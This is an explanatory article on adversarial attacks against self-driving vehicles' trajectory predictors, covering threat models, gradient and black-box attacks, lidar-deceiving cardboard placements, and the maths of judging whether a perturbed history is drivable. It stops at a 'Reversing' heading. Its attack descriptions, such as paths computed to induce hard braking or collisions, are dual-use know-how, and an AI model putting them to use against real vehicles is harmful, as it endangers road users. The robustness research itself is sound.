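# Why realistic adversarial histories for autonomous-vehicle trajectory predictors are hard to generate

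## What a trajectory predictor sees and how an attack changes it

A trajectory predictor is the part of a self-driving system that forecasts where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. Most predictors are neural networks that rely mainly on each road user's recent positions. The self-driving vehicle, or ego vehicle, uses the forecast to plan its own motion. For example, it brakes if the predictor forecasts that a car in the next lane will cut in.

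Small, well-chosen changes to a neural network's input can cause large errors in its output. Researchers call an input with such changes adversarial. A trajectory predictor's input is mostly a record of recent movement, so an attacker has to change how one car appears to have moved. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) presented the first such attack on predictors for self-driving vehicles, and a small literature has followed. Much of it concerns whether a real car could have driven the changed path.

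### From sensor readings to a forecast

The ego vehicle's cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) pick up a car in the lane to its left. A detection model turns the raw readings into a three-dimensional box with a position, size, heading and confidence score (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*). A tracker links this box to earlier boxes for the same car, and the resulting sequence of past positions is the car's history. The trajectory predictor takes the histories of the road users in view, often along with a map, and outputs future positions for each. The planner then chooses a path for the ego vehicle that avoids those positions. This process repeats continuously. At the robotaxi company Zoox, the system forecasts up to about eight seconds ahead and recalculates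 every tenth of a second, according to Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once*.

The history a trajectory predictor receives contains little information. On nuScenes, a public collection of urban driving recordings, Zhang and colleagues gave their predictors four past positions, half a second apart, and had them predict the next twelve. The benchmark task in Waymo's *Motion Prediction* provides one second of past movement and requires a prediction of the next eight seconds. Of the three predictors that Zhang and colleagues attacked, FQA used only positions, GRIP++ used positions and headings, and Trajectron++ used positions, physical dynamics and, in one version, a map. None of them received the steering-wheel angle, the pedal pressure, the driver's intention or any record of what the car did between samples.

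The positions are also estimates. A tracker on the road loses cars behind vans and sometimes swaps the identities of two cars. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) criticizes benchmarks for usually assuming perfect, noise-free input from perception.

### Which systems still pass tracks to a predictor

Autoware, an open-source driving system, uses nearly the standard form of this chain. Autoware Foundation's *autoware_simpl_prediction* documents a component that takes in a list of tracked objects, stores 48 past steps for each and returns up to six alternative futures of 80 steps. Zoox still tracks objects explicitly too. Its job advertisement *Senior Machine Learning Engineer* (2026) describes a role defining how the vehicle produces its "core tracking results". Aurora's *AI Transparency* explains that the company,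 which builds self-driving technology, keeps internal predictions of what other drivers will do so that its engineers can trace a failure to its cause.

Tesla and Wayve, by contrast, both describe a single network that learns the whole driving task. Tesla scrapped its older modular code to adopt this approach, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists Rivian among the other carmakers doing the same.

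Waymo's design falls between the two. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which training signals flow through the entire network, but the network also produces explicit objects, and a decoder predicts the behaviour of other road users. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects pure end-to-end driving and describes a separate layer that checks every proposed path of the ego vehicle against physical limits and traffic law. It is less clear whether the decoder reads anything like a list of past coordinates. According to Understanding AI, the decoder probably receives each object as a vector in a format the network has learned.

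"End-to-end" mostly describes how a system learns, not what is inside it. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many influential end-to-end systems keep structured intermediate stages. One of their examples, UniAD, has detection, tracking and prediction inside a network whose final objective is the plan. An attack on a history applies directly to Autoware's design, but to a Tesla only by analogy, since it may have no separate list of positions to change.

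Another car can still endanger a system that drops the list. *Challenger* (2025) computes a physically feasible hostile path for a background car and generates driving video of it to test end-to-end systems. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) chooses a nearby vehicle's path by scoring candidates on plausibility, smoothness and the likelihood of a collision. Both methods again raise the question of what a real car can do.

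### Notation and error measures

The attack papers write all this in much the same way, and the notation here follows Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, with small simplifications. Number the time steps so that 0 is the present. The history has H past positions, the future has T positions, and the sampling interval Δt separates each position from the next:

X = ( x(−H+1), …, x(0) )  and  Y = ( y(1), …, y(T) )

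The predictor P turns the history X into a forecast, Ŷ = P(X). P also uses the map and the other road users' histories, which this notation omits. An attack adds a perturbation δ, one small shift for each past position. The adversarial history is X′ = X + δ, and the forecast becomes P(X′). In the nuScenes setup, which has four past positions, δ is eight numbers.

Two measures of error appear in nearly every paper. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between forecast and actual positions, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

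ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖ŷ(t) − y(t)‖, summed over t = 1, …, T

FDE = ‖ŷ(T) − y(T)‖

If a three-step forecast misses by 0.5 m, 1 m and 3 m, its ADE is 1.5 m and its FDE is 3 m. These scores may not be comparable between papers, because many predictors output several possible futures. Zhang and colleagues scored only the most probable future, whereas *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) averages over all of them.

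Neither measure accounts for direction. A forecast that wrongly sends a parked car off the road may have a large ADE without affecting anyone. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured the average error to the left, right, front and rear, and assumed that an error of half a lane width, about 1.85 m, would probably change the ego vehicle's behaviour.

### How the search works

The attacker wants the δ that makes the forecast as wrong as possible while staying inside a set C of allowed changes. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss L, usually the error with a minus sign in front, so that pushing the loss down pushes the error up. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each round moves a little way against the gradient and then, if that has broken a limit, goes back to the nearest allowed point:

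δ̂ = δ − α·∇L(δ)

new δ = the point of C closest to δ̂

Here α is the step size. A toy example shows both moves. A car drives straight, and the predictor uses only its sideways position, measured in metres with left as positive. Every recorded value is 0. The predictor extends the sideways motion between the last two values, a and then b, by one more step, so its forecast is b + (b − a) = 2b − a. The attacker wants that forecast too far left, may shift each value by at most 0.5 m, and uses α = 0.2. The loss is −(2b − a), and its gradient with respect to (a, b) is (1, −2).

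In the first round (a, b) goes from (0, 0) to (−0.2, 0.4). Both shifts are within the limit and the projection has nothing to do. The forecast is now 1 m to the left. The second round gives (−0.4, 0.8), but 0.8 is too much, so the projection cuts it to 0.5. The attacker ends with (−0.4, 0.5) and a forecast 1.4 m to the left of where the original car went. (A real predictor's gradient would change from one round to the next; this one is constant.)

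The half-metre limit still allows a violent swerve. If the samples are half a second apart and the value before a was also 0, the toy car moves 0.4 m right and then 0.9 m left, which requires a sideways acceleration of at least 5 m/s² at some moment.

Real attacks run for many more rounds, with limits of a similar size. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) applies PGD to a car's acceleration and steering instead of its coordinates. On left turns from a driving simulator, the ADE of Trajectron++ rose from 0.47 m to 0.66 m when the history could shift by 0.25 m, and to 2.06 m when it could shift by 1 m. The size of the change is evidently a poor guide to how much the error grows. On recordings from German roundabouts, the 0.25 m limit raised the ADE of Trajectron++ from 0.12 m to 4.99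 m, but that of another predictor, ADAPT, only from 0.54 m to 0.66 m.

### Who the attacker is

In the usual threat model, an attacker drives near the ego vehicle along a path computed in advance. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the attacker chooses a stretch of time just ahead, forecasts how the surrounding traffic will move during it, computes the adversarial path and drives exactly that path, perhaps using software to control the car. In their main example, the attacking vehicle travels alongside the ego vehicle and never leaves its lane. Shifting its path by at most half a metre over three seconds raises the average leftward prediction error from 0.18 m to 1.27 m. The predictor therefore forecasts a lane change, and the planning logic of Baidu's Apollo driving software responds by braking at 12 m/s², which exceeds its own limit for normal driving and, on a motorway, risks a rear-end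 collision.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the predictor's internal parameters and can compute gradients, which PGD requires. Cao and colleagues also give the attacker the true future paths of everyone on the road, which no actual driver has. They justify this with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows how it works. This seems reasonable for finding the worst case.

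With black-box access, the attacker sees only the predictor's output. The black-box method of Zhang and colleagues keeps ten candidate perturbations and moves them towards the best found so far. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses only whether the forecast is wrong by more than a set amount. Its search starts from a history that already causes such an error and moves gradually back towards the original for as long as the error stays above that amount. The attack made one manoeuvre look like another in 41 to 81% of cases, with shifts below 0.45 m.

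Keeping the model secret seems to offer weak protection. In one comparison on the Apolloscape dataset, Zhang and colleagues found their black-box attack about as strong as their white-box one, which is less surprising given how few numbers there are to search over. Perturbations computed on one predictor also raised the error of another about 90% of the time. But a black-box attacker still needs a predictor to query, often hundreds of times, and cannot query the one in a stranger's car.

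An attacker can also create a false history without driving. Lou and colleagues placed pieces of cardboard around a parked car so that the ego vehicle's lidar system misjudged the car's bounding box. The predictor then forecast that the parked car would pull out. In tests on nuScenes data, up to 63% of attacks led to a collision, and the method also worked against a real test vehicle. This kind of false history is limited by how cardboard can alter the lidar detections, rather than by how a car can move, as it would be if the attacker had to drive it.

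### Three demands on an adversarial history

Researchers commonly require that an adversarial history be something a vehicle could drive, stay close to the original, and look like ordinary driving.

The second requirement limits how much the history can change. Cao and colleagues note that after a large change, one can no longer tell whether the predictor was fooled or the history now means something else. A car that really does start to change lanes should get a different forecast. Zhang and colleagues set their limit at 1 m because a car 1.7 m wide, starting in the centre of a lane about 3.7 m wide, can shift that far before it crosses the line. The third requirement excludes reckless manoeuvres, which the ego vehicle might flag as abnormal and which would justify a cautious response anyway.

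A history can easily have one of these properties without the others. An emergency swerve is drivable but far from ordinary, and a gentle lane change is drivable and ordinary but not close to a history of going straight. A history can also be close to the original but impossible to drive. For example, if positions are a tenth of a second apart and a single position of a car going straight is moved 10 cm to the side, the car would need a sideways acceleration of at least 20 m/s² at some instant to pass through that point and be back in line at the next. Cao and colleagues put the maximum for a top-tier sports car at around 10 m/s².

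The positions in a history depend on one another because a single moving object produced them all. Basic image attacks don't face this constraint. An attacker with access to the image file can alter any pixel slightly and still have an image, and no object in the world has to move to account for the change. Even the attacks in *Off the Rails* (2026), which target end-to-end driving systems, perturb the camera images or place a printed patch in the camera's view.

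A bad forecast is evidence of a danger on the road if a vehicle could drive the history that produced it. Otherwise, it may show only that the network forecasts badly from movements that will never occur on the road.

It is hard to tell the two apart because speed, acceleration and curvature (how sharply the path bends) cannot be estimated reliably from a few widely spaced positions. Even with good estimates, no simple test can determine whether a real vehicle could have driven the path.

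## Why speed, acceleration and curvature are hard to recover from sparse positions

Analysts usually have to estimate a car's speed, acceleration and curvature from its recorded positions. Cao and colleagues explain that estimating acceleration and curvature requires positions close together in time, whereas trackers usually supply positions that are far apart. Faster sampling shortens the gaps but amplifies the effect of position errors on the estimates.

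### How often datasets and vehicles record positions

Attack papers use public traffic recordings sampled at 2 to 10 Hz. The table includes Baidu's Apollo driving software for comparison.

| Data | Sampling rate | History | Forecast | Other motion data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2 Hz | 4 positions (2 s) | 6 s | Heading |
| Apolloscape | 2 Hz | 6 positions (3 s) | 3 s | Heading |
| NGSIM | 10 Hz, often reduced to 5 Hz | 15 positions at 5 Hz (3 s) | 5 s | Speed and acceleration, computed from positions |
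| Waymo Open Motion | 10 Hz | 11 positions (1 s) | 8 s | Heading and velocity |
| Argoverse 2 | 10 Hz | 50 positions (5 s) | 6 s | Heading and velocity |
| Baidu Apollo | 10 Hz | About 20 positions (2 s) | 3 s, extended to 8 s | Varies by model |

Zhang and colleagues used the first three settings in their attacks, and they also report the history length and rate for Baidu Apollo 6.0. The Apolloscape setting matches the rules of a 2019 prediction contest, which Zhang, Ma and Yang (2020) summarize in *CVPR 2019 WAD Challenge on Trajectory Prediction and 3D Perception*. NGSIM is a US government project that filmed motorway traffic from tall buildings. *A Survey on Deep-Learning Approaches for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that NGSIM prescribes no history length, but *GRIP++* (2019) also uses three seconds of history.

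Each scene in the Waymo data has 91 steps, of which 80 are in the future, leaving ten past positions and the present one (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021, *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*). Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) interpolated the *Argoverse 2* data to intervals of exactly 0.1 s, so not every position is a direct measurement. The Baidu forecast comes from an earlier version of the software. *Data Driven Prediction Architecture for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that predicts 30 positions 0.1 s apart and a simpler motion model that extends the forecast to eight seconds.

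nuScenes has a low rate because labelling is expensive. The lidar on its recording cars turned 20 times a second, but human annotators drew boxes on only two frames per second (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, *nuScenes*, 2019). *CrossLiDAR* (2026) counts about 400,000 lidar sweeps in the dataset and about 40,000 annotated frames. Ettinger and colleagues considered hand labelling too expensive for a dataset as large as theirs, so they used an automatic system that could label every tenth of a second.

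Cao and colleagues give a different reason for sparse sampling: a vehicle's computing hardware limits how often it can query the tracker. This seems less convincing for current systems, given that Baidu Apollo uses 10 Hz. Developers may also have little incentive to sample faster, since Zhang and colleagues saw no clear relation between prediction accuracy and either the sampling rate or the length of the history.

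Some attacks are developed at one sampling rate and tested at another. In *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, Yu, Han and colleagues used the annotated 2 Hz frames of nuScenes to search for places to put cardboard near a parked car, then tested those places on the unannotated 20 Hz data.

### What the differences between positions measure

Take the position p[k] along one direction at sample k. The standard estimates are:

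speed = (p[k+1] − p[k]) / Δt

acceleration = (p[k+1] − 2p[k] + p[k−1]) / Δt²

jerk = (p[k+2] − 3p[k+1] + 3p[k] − p[k−1]) / Δt³

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Estimating speed takes two positions, acceleration three and jerk four, so the four positions in a nuScenes history give three speeds, two accelerations and one value of jerk. The data don't show how the car was moving before the first sample, so Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) assume that speed and heading stay constant over the first two time steps. They acknowledge that this may be untrue.

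The speed estimate is exactly the average speed between two samples. The acceleration estimate, which mathematicians call a second difference, is also an average, but a weighted one. To see this, write t_k for the time of the middle sample. The distance travelled after it is the integral of the speed v:

p[k+1] − p[k] = ∫ v(t) dt, for t from t_k to t_k + Δt

The distance travelled just before it is the same integral with v(t − Δt) in place of v(t). Subtracting one from the other gives

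p[k+1] − 2p[k] + p[k−1] = ∫ [v(t) − v(t − Δt)] dt, for t from t_k to t_k + Δt

The bracket is the change in speed over the preceding Δt, which equals the integral of the true acceleration a over that time. The right-hand side therefore adds up acceleration over a sliding window of length Δt. The window starts just before the middle sample and ends just after it. It covers the moment t_k throughout, and it covers a moment s further away for a total of only Δt − |s − t_k|. Dividing by Δt² gives

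estimated acceleration = ∫ w(s)·a(s) ds, for s from t_k − Δt to t_k + Δt

w(s) = (Δt − |s − t_k|) / Δt²

The weights w add up to 1 and form a triangle, highest at the middle sample and falling to zero at its two neighbours. At 2 Hz, each estimate therefore averages the acceleration over one second. Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008) point out in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* that, for sampled data, widening the step between positions likewise has the same effect as a triangular moving average of the accelerations.

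An average cannot exceed its largest value, so if exact positions give an estimate of 12 m/s², the car must have reached at least 12 m/s² at some instant. The previous section's lower limits on sideways acceleration, for the swerving toy car and the single displaced position, follow from this rule. The rule also holds in two dimensions, because an average of vectors cannot be longer than the longest of them.

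A second difference can prove that a car exceeded an acceleration limit, but it cannot prove that the car stayed within one, because an estimate of 3 m/s² is compatible with a much higher peak that lasted a fraction of a second.

Samples can pass the check even if no path within the limit goes through them. Suppose the limit is 8 m/s² and the positions are 0, 5, 12 and 17 m, half a second apart. The speeds are 10, 14 and 10 m/s, so the estimated accelerations are +8 and −8 m/s², which just pass. Each estimate is a weighted average of the car's acceleration over one second, so a car that stays within the limit can produce the +8 only by accelerating at 8 m/s² for the whole first second. The −8 requires it to brake at 8 m/s² from 0.5 s to 1.5 s, and it can't do both between 0.5 s and 1 s. On the gentlest path through these four points, the car accelerates at 10.7 m/s² for 0.75 s and then brakes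 equally hard for 0.75 s, which is slightly more than the 10 m/s² of a top-tier sports car.

### Two movements that 2 Hz sampling distorts

A car travels at 10 m/s, brakes at 8 m/s² from 0.25 s to 0.75 s, and continues at 6 m/s. At 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 s it has covered 0, 4.75, 8.0 and 11.0 m. These positions give speeds of 9.5, 6.5 and 6.0 m/s, and so accelerations of

(6.5 − 9.5) / 0.5 = −6 m/s² and (6.0 − 6.5) / 0.5 = −1 m/s²

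In the estimates, the braking is somewhat weaker and tails off over a longer time. A check with a limit of 7 m/s² would accept these samples even though the car exceeded that limit. The estimates also depend on when the tracker samples. If every sample came a quarter of a second earlier, the same braking would give −4 and −4 m/s², each half the true value.

Sparse samples can miss sideways movement altogether. Suppose a car drives forward at a steady speed while weaving within its lane once per second, so that its sideways position in metres is 0.25·sin(2πt). At 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 s the sine is zero, so samples taken at those times lie on a straight line and every estimate of sideways acceleration is zero. The actual peak is 0.25·(2π)², or 9.9 m/s², about the limit for that sports car. Samples taken at 0.25 s, 0.75 s and so on would fall at the two extremes of the weave, but the estimates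 would still reach only 4 m/s². At 10 Hz, with the first sample at 0 s, they would reach 9.1 m/s².

In this example, the same samples fit both a calm, straight path and a weaving one at the limit of tyre grip. Few drivers would weave like this, and an attacker would gain nothing from it, because the predictor would receive the same samples as for a straight drive. An adversarial history should be judged by whether any drivable path fits its samples, which can't be determined in general from estimates based on differences between positions.

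Caesar and colleagues, however, found in a preliminary analysis that 2 Hz annotations are robust to interpolation to 10 or 20 Hz, and they cite a similar conclusion about H3D, another driving dataset. This is plausible for positions. Linear interpolation between the braking car's samples never misplaces it by more than 14 cm.

If those straight lines are resampled at 10 Hz, however, the second difference gives an acceleration of −30 m/s² at 0.5 s, −5 m/s² at 1.0 s and zero everywhere else. A smooth curve would avoid these spikes, but the acceleration between samples would depend on which curve the analyst chose. Cao and colleagues use linear interpolation only as a starting point and then search for a denser path that obeys a model of how cars move.

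### How differencing amplifies position errors

The averaging rule assumes exact positions. Suppose instead that each recorded position has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The error in the second difference is one position's error, minus twice the next, plus the one after. Its variance is (1 + 4 + 1)·σ² = 6σ², so the estimated acceleration has an error of √6·σ/Δt², as Thiemann and colleagues also derive. The same method gives the errors in speed and jerk. For σ = 0.1 m they are:

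| Estimate | Error | At 2 Hz | At 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | √2·σ/Δt | 0.28 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Acceleration | √6·σ/Δt² | 1.0 m/s² | 24 m/s² |
| Jerk | √20·σ/Δt³ | 3.6 m/s³ | 450 m/s³ |

Sampling five times as often makes the estimated accelerations 25 times as noisy. At 10 Hz, the typical error is three times the braking in the example above.

A position error of 10 cm is within the normal range. Caesar and colleagues report that the nuScenes lidar is accurate to 2 cm, but that the recording car's own position can be off by up to 10 cm. The box around another vehicle adds its own error. However, errors are seldom independent from frame to frame. If a tracker places a car 10 cm too far left in one frame, it will probably make a similar error in the next, and a constant error cancels out of the second difference. Suppose errors one frame apart have a correlation of 0.9 and errors two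 frames apart have a correlation of 0.81. The acceleration error at 10 Hz then drops from 24 to 6.5 m/s², which is still too large for a useful check.

NGSIM provides the best-documented example of such errors. Its files include accelerations that, as far as Thiemann and colleagues could tell, were computed directly from the tracked positions. In the project's first dataset, which has 15 positions per second, two thirds of the accelerations exceed 3 m/s² in magnitude. One driver appears to switch between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. If noise were the only cause, independent position errors of about 1.3 cm would be enough to produce that two-thirds share.

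In two later NGSIM datasets, both at 10 Hz, about 10% of accelerations exceed 3 m/s² in magnitude, and speeds cluster around values roughly 0.7 m/s apart. Thiemann and colleagues ruled out simple rounding of the positions as the cause of the clustering and suspected a later processing step. *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* (2020) found the same implausible switching in one of these datasets. *Learning the smoothness of noisy curves with application to online curve estimation* (2020) reports that the distances, speeds and accelerations in NGSIM are also physically inconsistent with one another. The problem also affects newer recordings. *Beyond Lanes* (2026), which extracts vehicle paths from video, warns that small position errors can produce accelerations no real vehicle would have.

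Recordings from self-driving cars have similar faults. Ettinger and colleagues say that most earlier prediction datasets took their tracks directly from the car's onboard system, with large errors and movements that may be inconsistent from one frame to the next. For Waymo's dataset, they refine each object's boxes after the drive, using the whole recording, including frames from after the moment of prediction. The resulting tracks are cleaner than those a predictor receives on the road, where the tracker has no access to future frames. An acceleration check that works on Waymo's published histories may well perform worse on live ones.

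### What smoothing gains and loses

The usual remedy for noise is to smooth the data. A Savitzky-Golay filter, for example, takes an odd number of consecutive positions, fits a polynomial to them by least squares and reads the speed or acceleration from the fitted curve at the middle sample. It then moves on by one sample and repeats the fit. For a quadratic fitted to five positions, the acceleration is

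(2p[k−2] − p[k−1] − 2p[k] − p[k+1] + 2p[k+2]) / (7Δt²)

With independent errors, the noise in this estimate is 0.53·σ/Δt², less than a quarter of the second difference's noise. Fitting more positions reduces the noise further, but averages the acceleration over a longer time. The table shows four acceleration estimates for the car that brakes at 8 m/s², each centred on the middle of the braking. The noise column is again for independent errors of 0.1 m.

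| Estimate | Time covered | Result without noise | Error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second difference, 2 Hz | 1.0 s | −6.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| Second difference, 10 Hz | 0.2 s | −8.0 m/s² | 24 m/s² |
| Quadratic fit to 5 positions, 10 Hz | 0.4 s | −8.0 m/s² | 5.3 m/s² |
| Quadratic fit to 11 positions, 10 Hz | 1.0 s | −6.0 m/s² | 0.7 m/s² |

The last fit uses a complete Waymo history to estimate a single acceleration, and it underestimates the braking exactly as the 2 Hz estimate does. Sampling five times as often reduced the noise by only about 30%. Smoothing also lowers short peaks, so a history that briefly breaks a limit may pass the check.

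Thiemann and colleagues smoothed the NGSIM data with an exponentially weighted average, which gives less weight to positions further in time from the one being smoothed. They looked for the width beyond which more smoothing hardly reduced the spread of the accelerations, and chose 0.5 s for positions, 1 s for speeds and 4 s for accelerations. Four seconds is longer than any history in the first table except Argoverse 2's. The average also extends to three times that width on each side where the data allow. They could average over such long periods because NGSIM follows vehicles along at least half a kilometre of road.

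Smoothing is also a problem near the ends of a history, and the most recent end matters most to a predictor. The last position has no later ones to balance the earlier ones, so Thiemann and colleagues shrink the averaging window towards the ends and leave the last position unsmoothed. When a car accelerates steadily, symmetrical smoothing shifts every position slightly forward. The shift fades as the window shrinks, which creates a false change in speed. They therefore compute speeds and accelerations before smoothing. *Beyond Lanes* instead smooths positions first and then differentiates them.

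If each quantity is smoothed separately, the smoothed speed is no longer the rate of change of the smoothed position, as *Second-order models and traffic data from mobile sensors* (2012) observes. Montanino and Punzo's four-step repair of the NGSIM dataset, a standard method among traffic engineers, removes impossible accelerations while keeping the quantities consistent with one another. However, *Learning the smoothness of noisy curves* notes that its steps are finely tuned to that dataset.

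### Why one limit in metres means different things

The same arithmetic applies to an attacker's deliberate changes. Suppose each position may shift by at most δ metres. The estimated acceleration changes most when the middle position moves by δ one way and its two neighbours move by δ the other way. The second difference then changes by δ + 2δ + δ = 4δ, so the estimated acceleration changes by 4δ/Δt².

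| Largest shift allowed | 2 Hz | 5 Hz | 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 3.2 m/s² | 20 m/s² | 80 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 8 m/s² | 50 m/s² | 200 m/s² |
| 1 m | 16 m/s² | 100 m/s² | 400 m/s² |

Zhang and colleagues applied their 1 m limit, meant to keep a car in its lane, to datasets sampled at 2 Hz and at 5 Hz. It restricts acceleration only loosely at 2 Hz and hardly at all at 5 Hz, so their separate acceleration limits, taken from dataset statistics, have to keep acceleration realistic. They also tested a 0.2 m limit on Apolloscape, and the attack still raised the ADE by 86%. At 2 Hz, a 0.2 m shift can add no more than 3.2 m/s² to the estimated acceleration. At 10 Hz it could add 80 m/s², so a limit that allows only modest changes in acceleration on one dataset may allow absurd ones on another.

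Shifts would have to be limited to 12.5 cm at 2 Hz and 5 mm at 10 Hz to guarantee that they never change the acceleration estimate by more than 2 m/s². The 5 mm limit is smaller than most tracking errors, and it would also rule out harmless changes. For example, a car that drifts half a metre to the side and back over three seconds, along the curve 0.25·(1 − cos(2πt/3)), needs at most 1.1 m/s² of lateral acceleration. Only a zigzag produces the maximum change of 4δ/Δt², but attacks may well tend towards zigzags unless another constraint prevents it. Zhang and colleagues noticed that acceleration changes frequently in their adversarial histories but rarely in normal ones.

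The formula also gives a lower bound on the error in some recorded positions. Cao and colleagues report a maximum acceleration of over 20 m/s² in nuScenes, twice what a top-tier sports car can manage. If that figure comes from second differences of the 2 Hz positions, position errors must account for at least 10 m/s² of it. Setting 4δ/Δt² equal to 10 m/s² gives δ = 0.63 m, so at least one annotated position must be off by more than 60 cm.

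### Heading and curvature at low speed

Without a measured heading, the direction from one position to the next has to stand in for it. Schumann and colleagues compute speed and heading from each displacement, and then curvature from

κ = (change in heading) / (speed × Δt)

Curvature is estimated by dividing the change in heading by the distance travelled between samples, which shrinks as the car slows. The heading estimate also gets worse as this distance shrinks. If two positions d metres apart have independent sideways errors of σ, the direction between them has an error of about √2·σ/d radians. With σ = 0.1 m and a sampling rate of 2 Hz, a car at 10 m/s travels 5 m between samples, and its heading is off by 1.6°. At 1 m/s it travels 0.5 m, and the error is 16°.

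Curvature is the difference between two such headings, divided by d again, so its error is about √6·σ/d². Halving the speed therefore quadruples the error. At 2 Hz, the curvature error is 0.01 per metre at 10 m/s, equal to the curvature of a gentle bend with a radius of 100 m. At 1 m/s it is about 1 per metre, equal to a turning radius of 1 m. Ordinary cars can't turn much more tightly than a radius of 5 m, or a curvature of 0.2 per metre, so noise alone can make a slow car appear to exceed its steering limit. At 10 Hz this can happen even at 10 m/s, where the error is 0.24 per metre.

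When a car stands still, the displacement between samples is only noise, and the computed heading can point anywhere. When a car starts rolling backwards, its displacement points the opposite way, which looks like an instant U-turn. To handle this, Schumann and colleagues treat the car as having switched between forward and reverse if its direction of movement differs from the previous heading by more than 90°. The speed then changes sign and the heading stays roughly the same. This works well for real reversing, but for a parked car with noisy positions it would probably produce a series of tiny movements back and forth.

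Direct measurements avoid much of this. A detector can estimate a car's heading from the shape of its box, whether or not the car is moving, and nuScenes, Apolloscape, Waymo and Argoverse 2 supply headings. Radar measures speed through the Doppler effect, and the units on the nuScenes cars are accurate to within 0.1 km/h. At 10 Hz, independent errors of that size would give an acceleration error of only 0.4 m/s². But radar measures only movement towards or away from the sensor, and a list of past positions does not include radar readings.

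Measured speeds and headings describe the original drive, so they no longer match once an attacker shifts the positions. Zhang and colleagues therefore recompute features such as velocity from the shifted positions, which brings back the errors of differencing.

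## How to judge whether a vehicle could drive a given path

Judging whether a car could drive a path requires a model of how cars move and limits on what they can do, even if the car's exact speed and heading are known at every sample. Attack papers usually use the kinematic bicycle model. The limits are harder to choose because the tightest one at road speeds depends on speed, steering and braking together.

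### The kinematic bicycle model and its inverse

The model replaces a car's two front wheels with one steerable wheel and its two rear wheels with one fixed wheel. "Kinematic" means that it describes the geometry of movement and leaves out masses and forces. *Learning-based Observer Evaluated on the Kinematic Bicycle Model* (2023) lists its assumptions: the road is flat, the body does not lean or pitch, and the wheels roll without slipping, which is realistic only at low speed. Under these assumptions, a given steering angle always puts the car on the same circle. If φ is the angle of the front wheel and L is the wheelbase (the distance between the axles), then

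κ = tan(φ) / L

Attack papers mostly skip the steering angle and treat the curvature κ as a control input, alongside the acceleration a. The state is the position (x, y), the heading θ and the speed v. Schumann and colleagues update it as follows:

v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t)·Δt

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v(t)·κ(t)·Δt

x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t+1)·cos θ(t+1)·Δt

y(t+1) = y(t) + v(t+1)·sin θ(t+1)·Δt

Cao and colleagues move the car with its old speed and heading instead, so an input takes one step longer to affect the position.

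The inverse goes from positions to inputs with the previous section's difference formulas. In this notation, each displacement gives v(t+1) and θ(t+1), and then

a(t) = (v(t+1) − v(t)) / Δt

κ(t) = (θ(t+1) − θ(t)) / (v(t)·Δt)

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and its path is sampled every half second. It brakes at 2 m/s² for two steps while curving left, then holds its speed and curves right.

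| Time | a over the last step | κ over the last step | Speed | Heading | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | – | – | 10 m/s | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0.5 s | −2 m/s² | 0.02 per metre | 9 m/s | 0.10 rad | (4.48, 0.45) |
| 1.0 s | −2 m/s² | 0.02 per metre | 8 m/s | 0.19 rad | (8.41, 1.20) |
| 1.5 s | 0 | −0.02 per metre | 8 m/s | 0.11 rad | (12.38, 1.64) |

In the second step, for example, the heading becomes 0.10 + 9 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.19 rad and the car travels 8 × 0.5 = 4 m in that direction.

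Now suppose that only the four positions are known. The displacements are 4.5, 4 and 4 m long, and they point at 0.10, 0.19 and 0.11 rad. The second step's inputs are a = (8 − 9)/0.5 = −2 m/s² and κ = 0.09/(9 × 0.5) = 0.02 per metre, and the third step's are 0 and −0.02, all correct. The first step's inputs cannot be recovered because there is no earlier displacement to compare with. Schumann and colleagues' rule sets both to zero and starts the car at 9 m/s and 0.10 rad. Running the inputs forwards from there reproduces the same four positions, although the real car was braking and turning from the start.

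Inverting the bicycle model gives inputs that reproduce any list of positions in which the car keeps moving, even if no real car could follow them. If a history jumps 5 m sideways in a tenth of a second, the inputs are enormous. Finding these inputs therefore doesn't show that a vehicle could drive the path unless they are also within its limits.

The equations are exact for the middle of the rear axle, but trackers usually report the centre of a box around the car. In a bend, this centre moves in a slightly different direction from the way the car points. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (Polack, Altché and colleagues, 2018) includes the angle between these two directions in its version of the model. Its formula gives 16° for a point 1.4 m ahead of the rear axle on a circle of 5 m radius. The simplified model leaves this angle out, which does little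 harm if the heading comes from displacements but creates a mismatch if it comes from the detected box.

### Reversing

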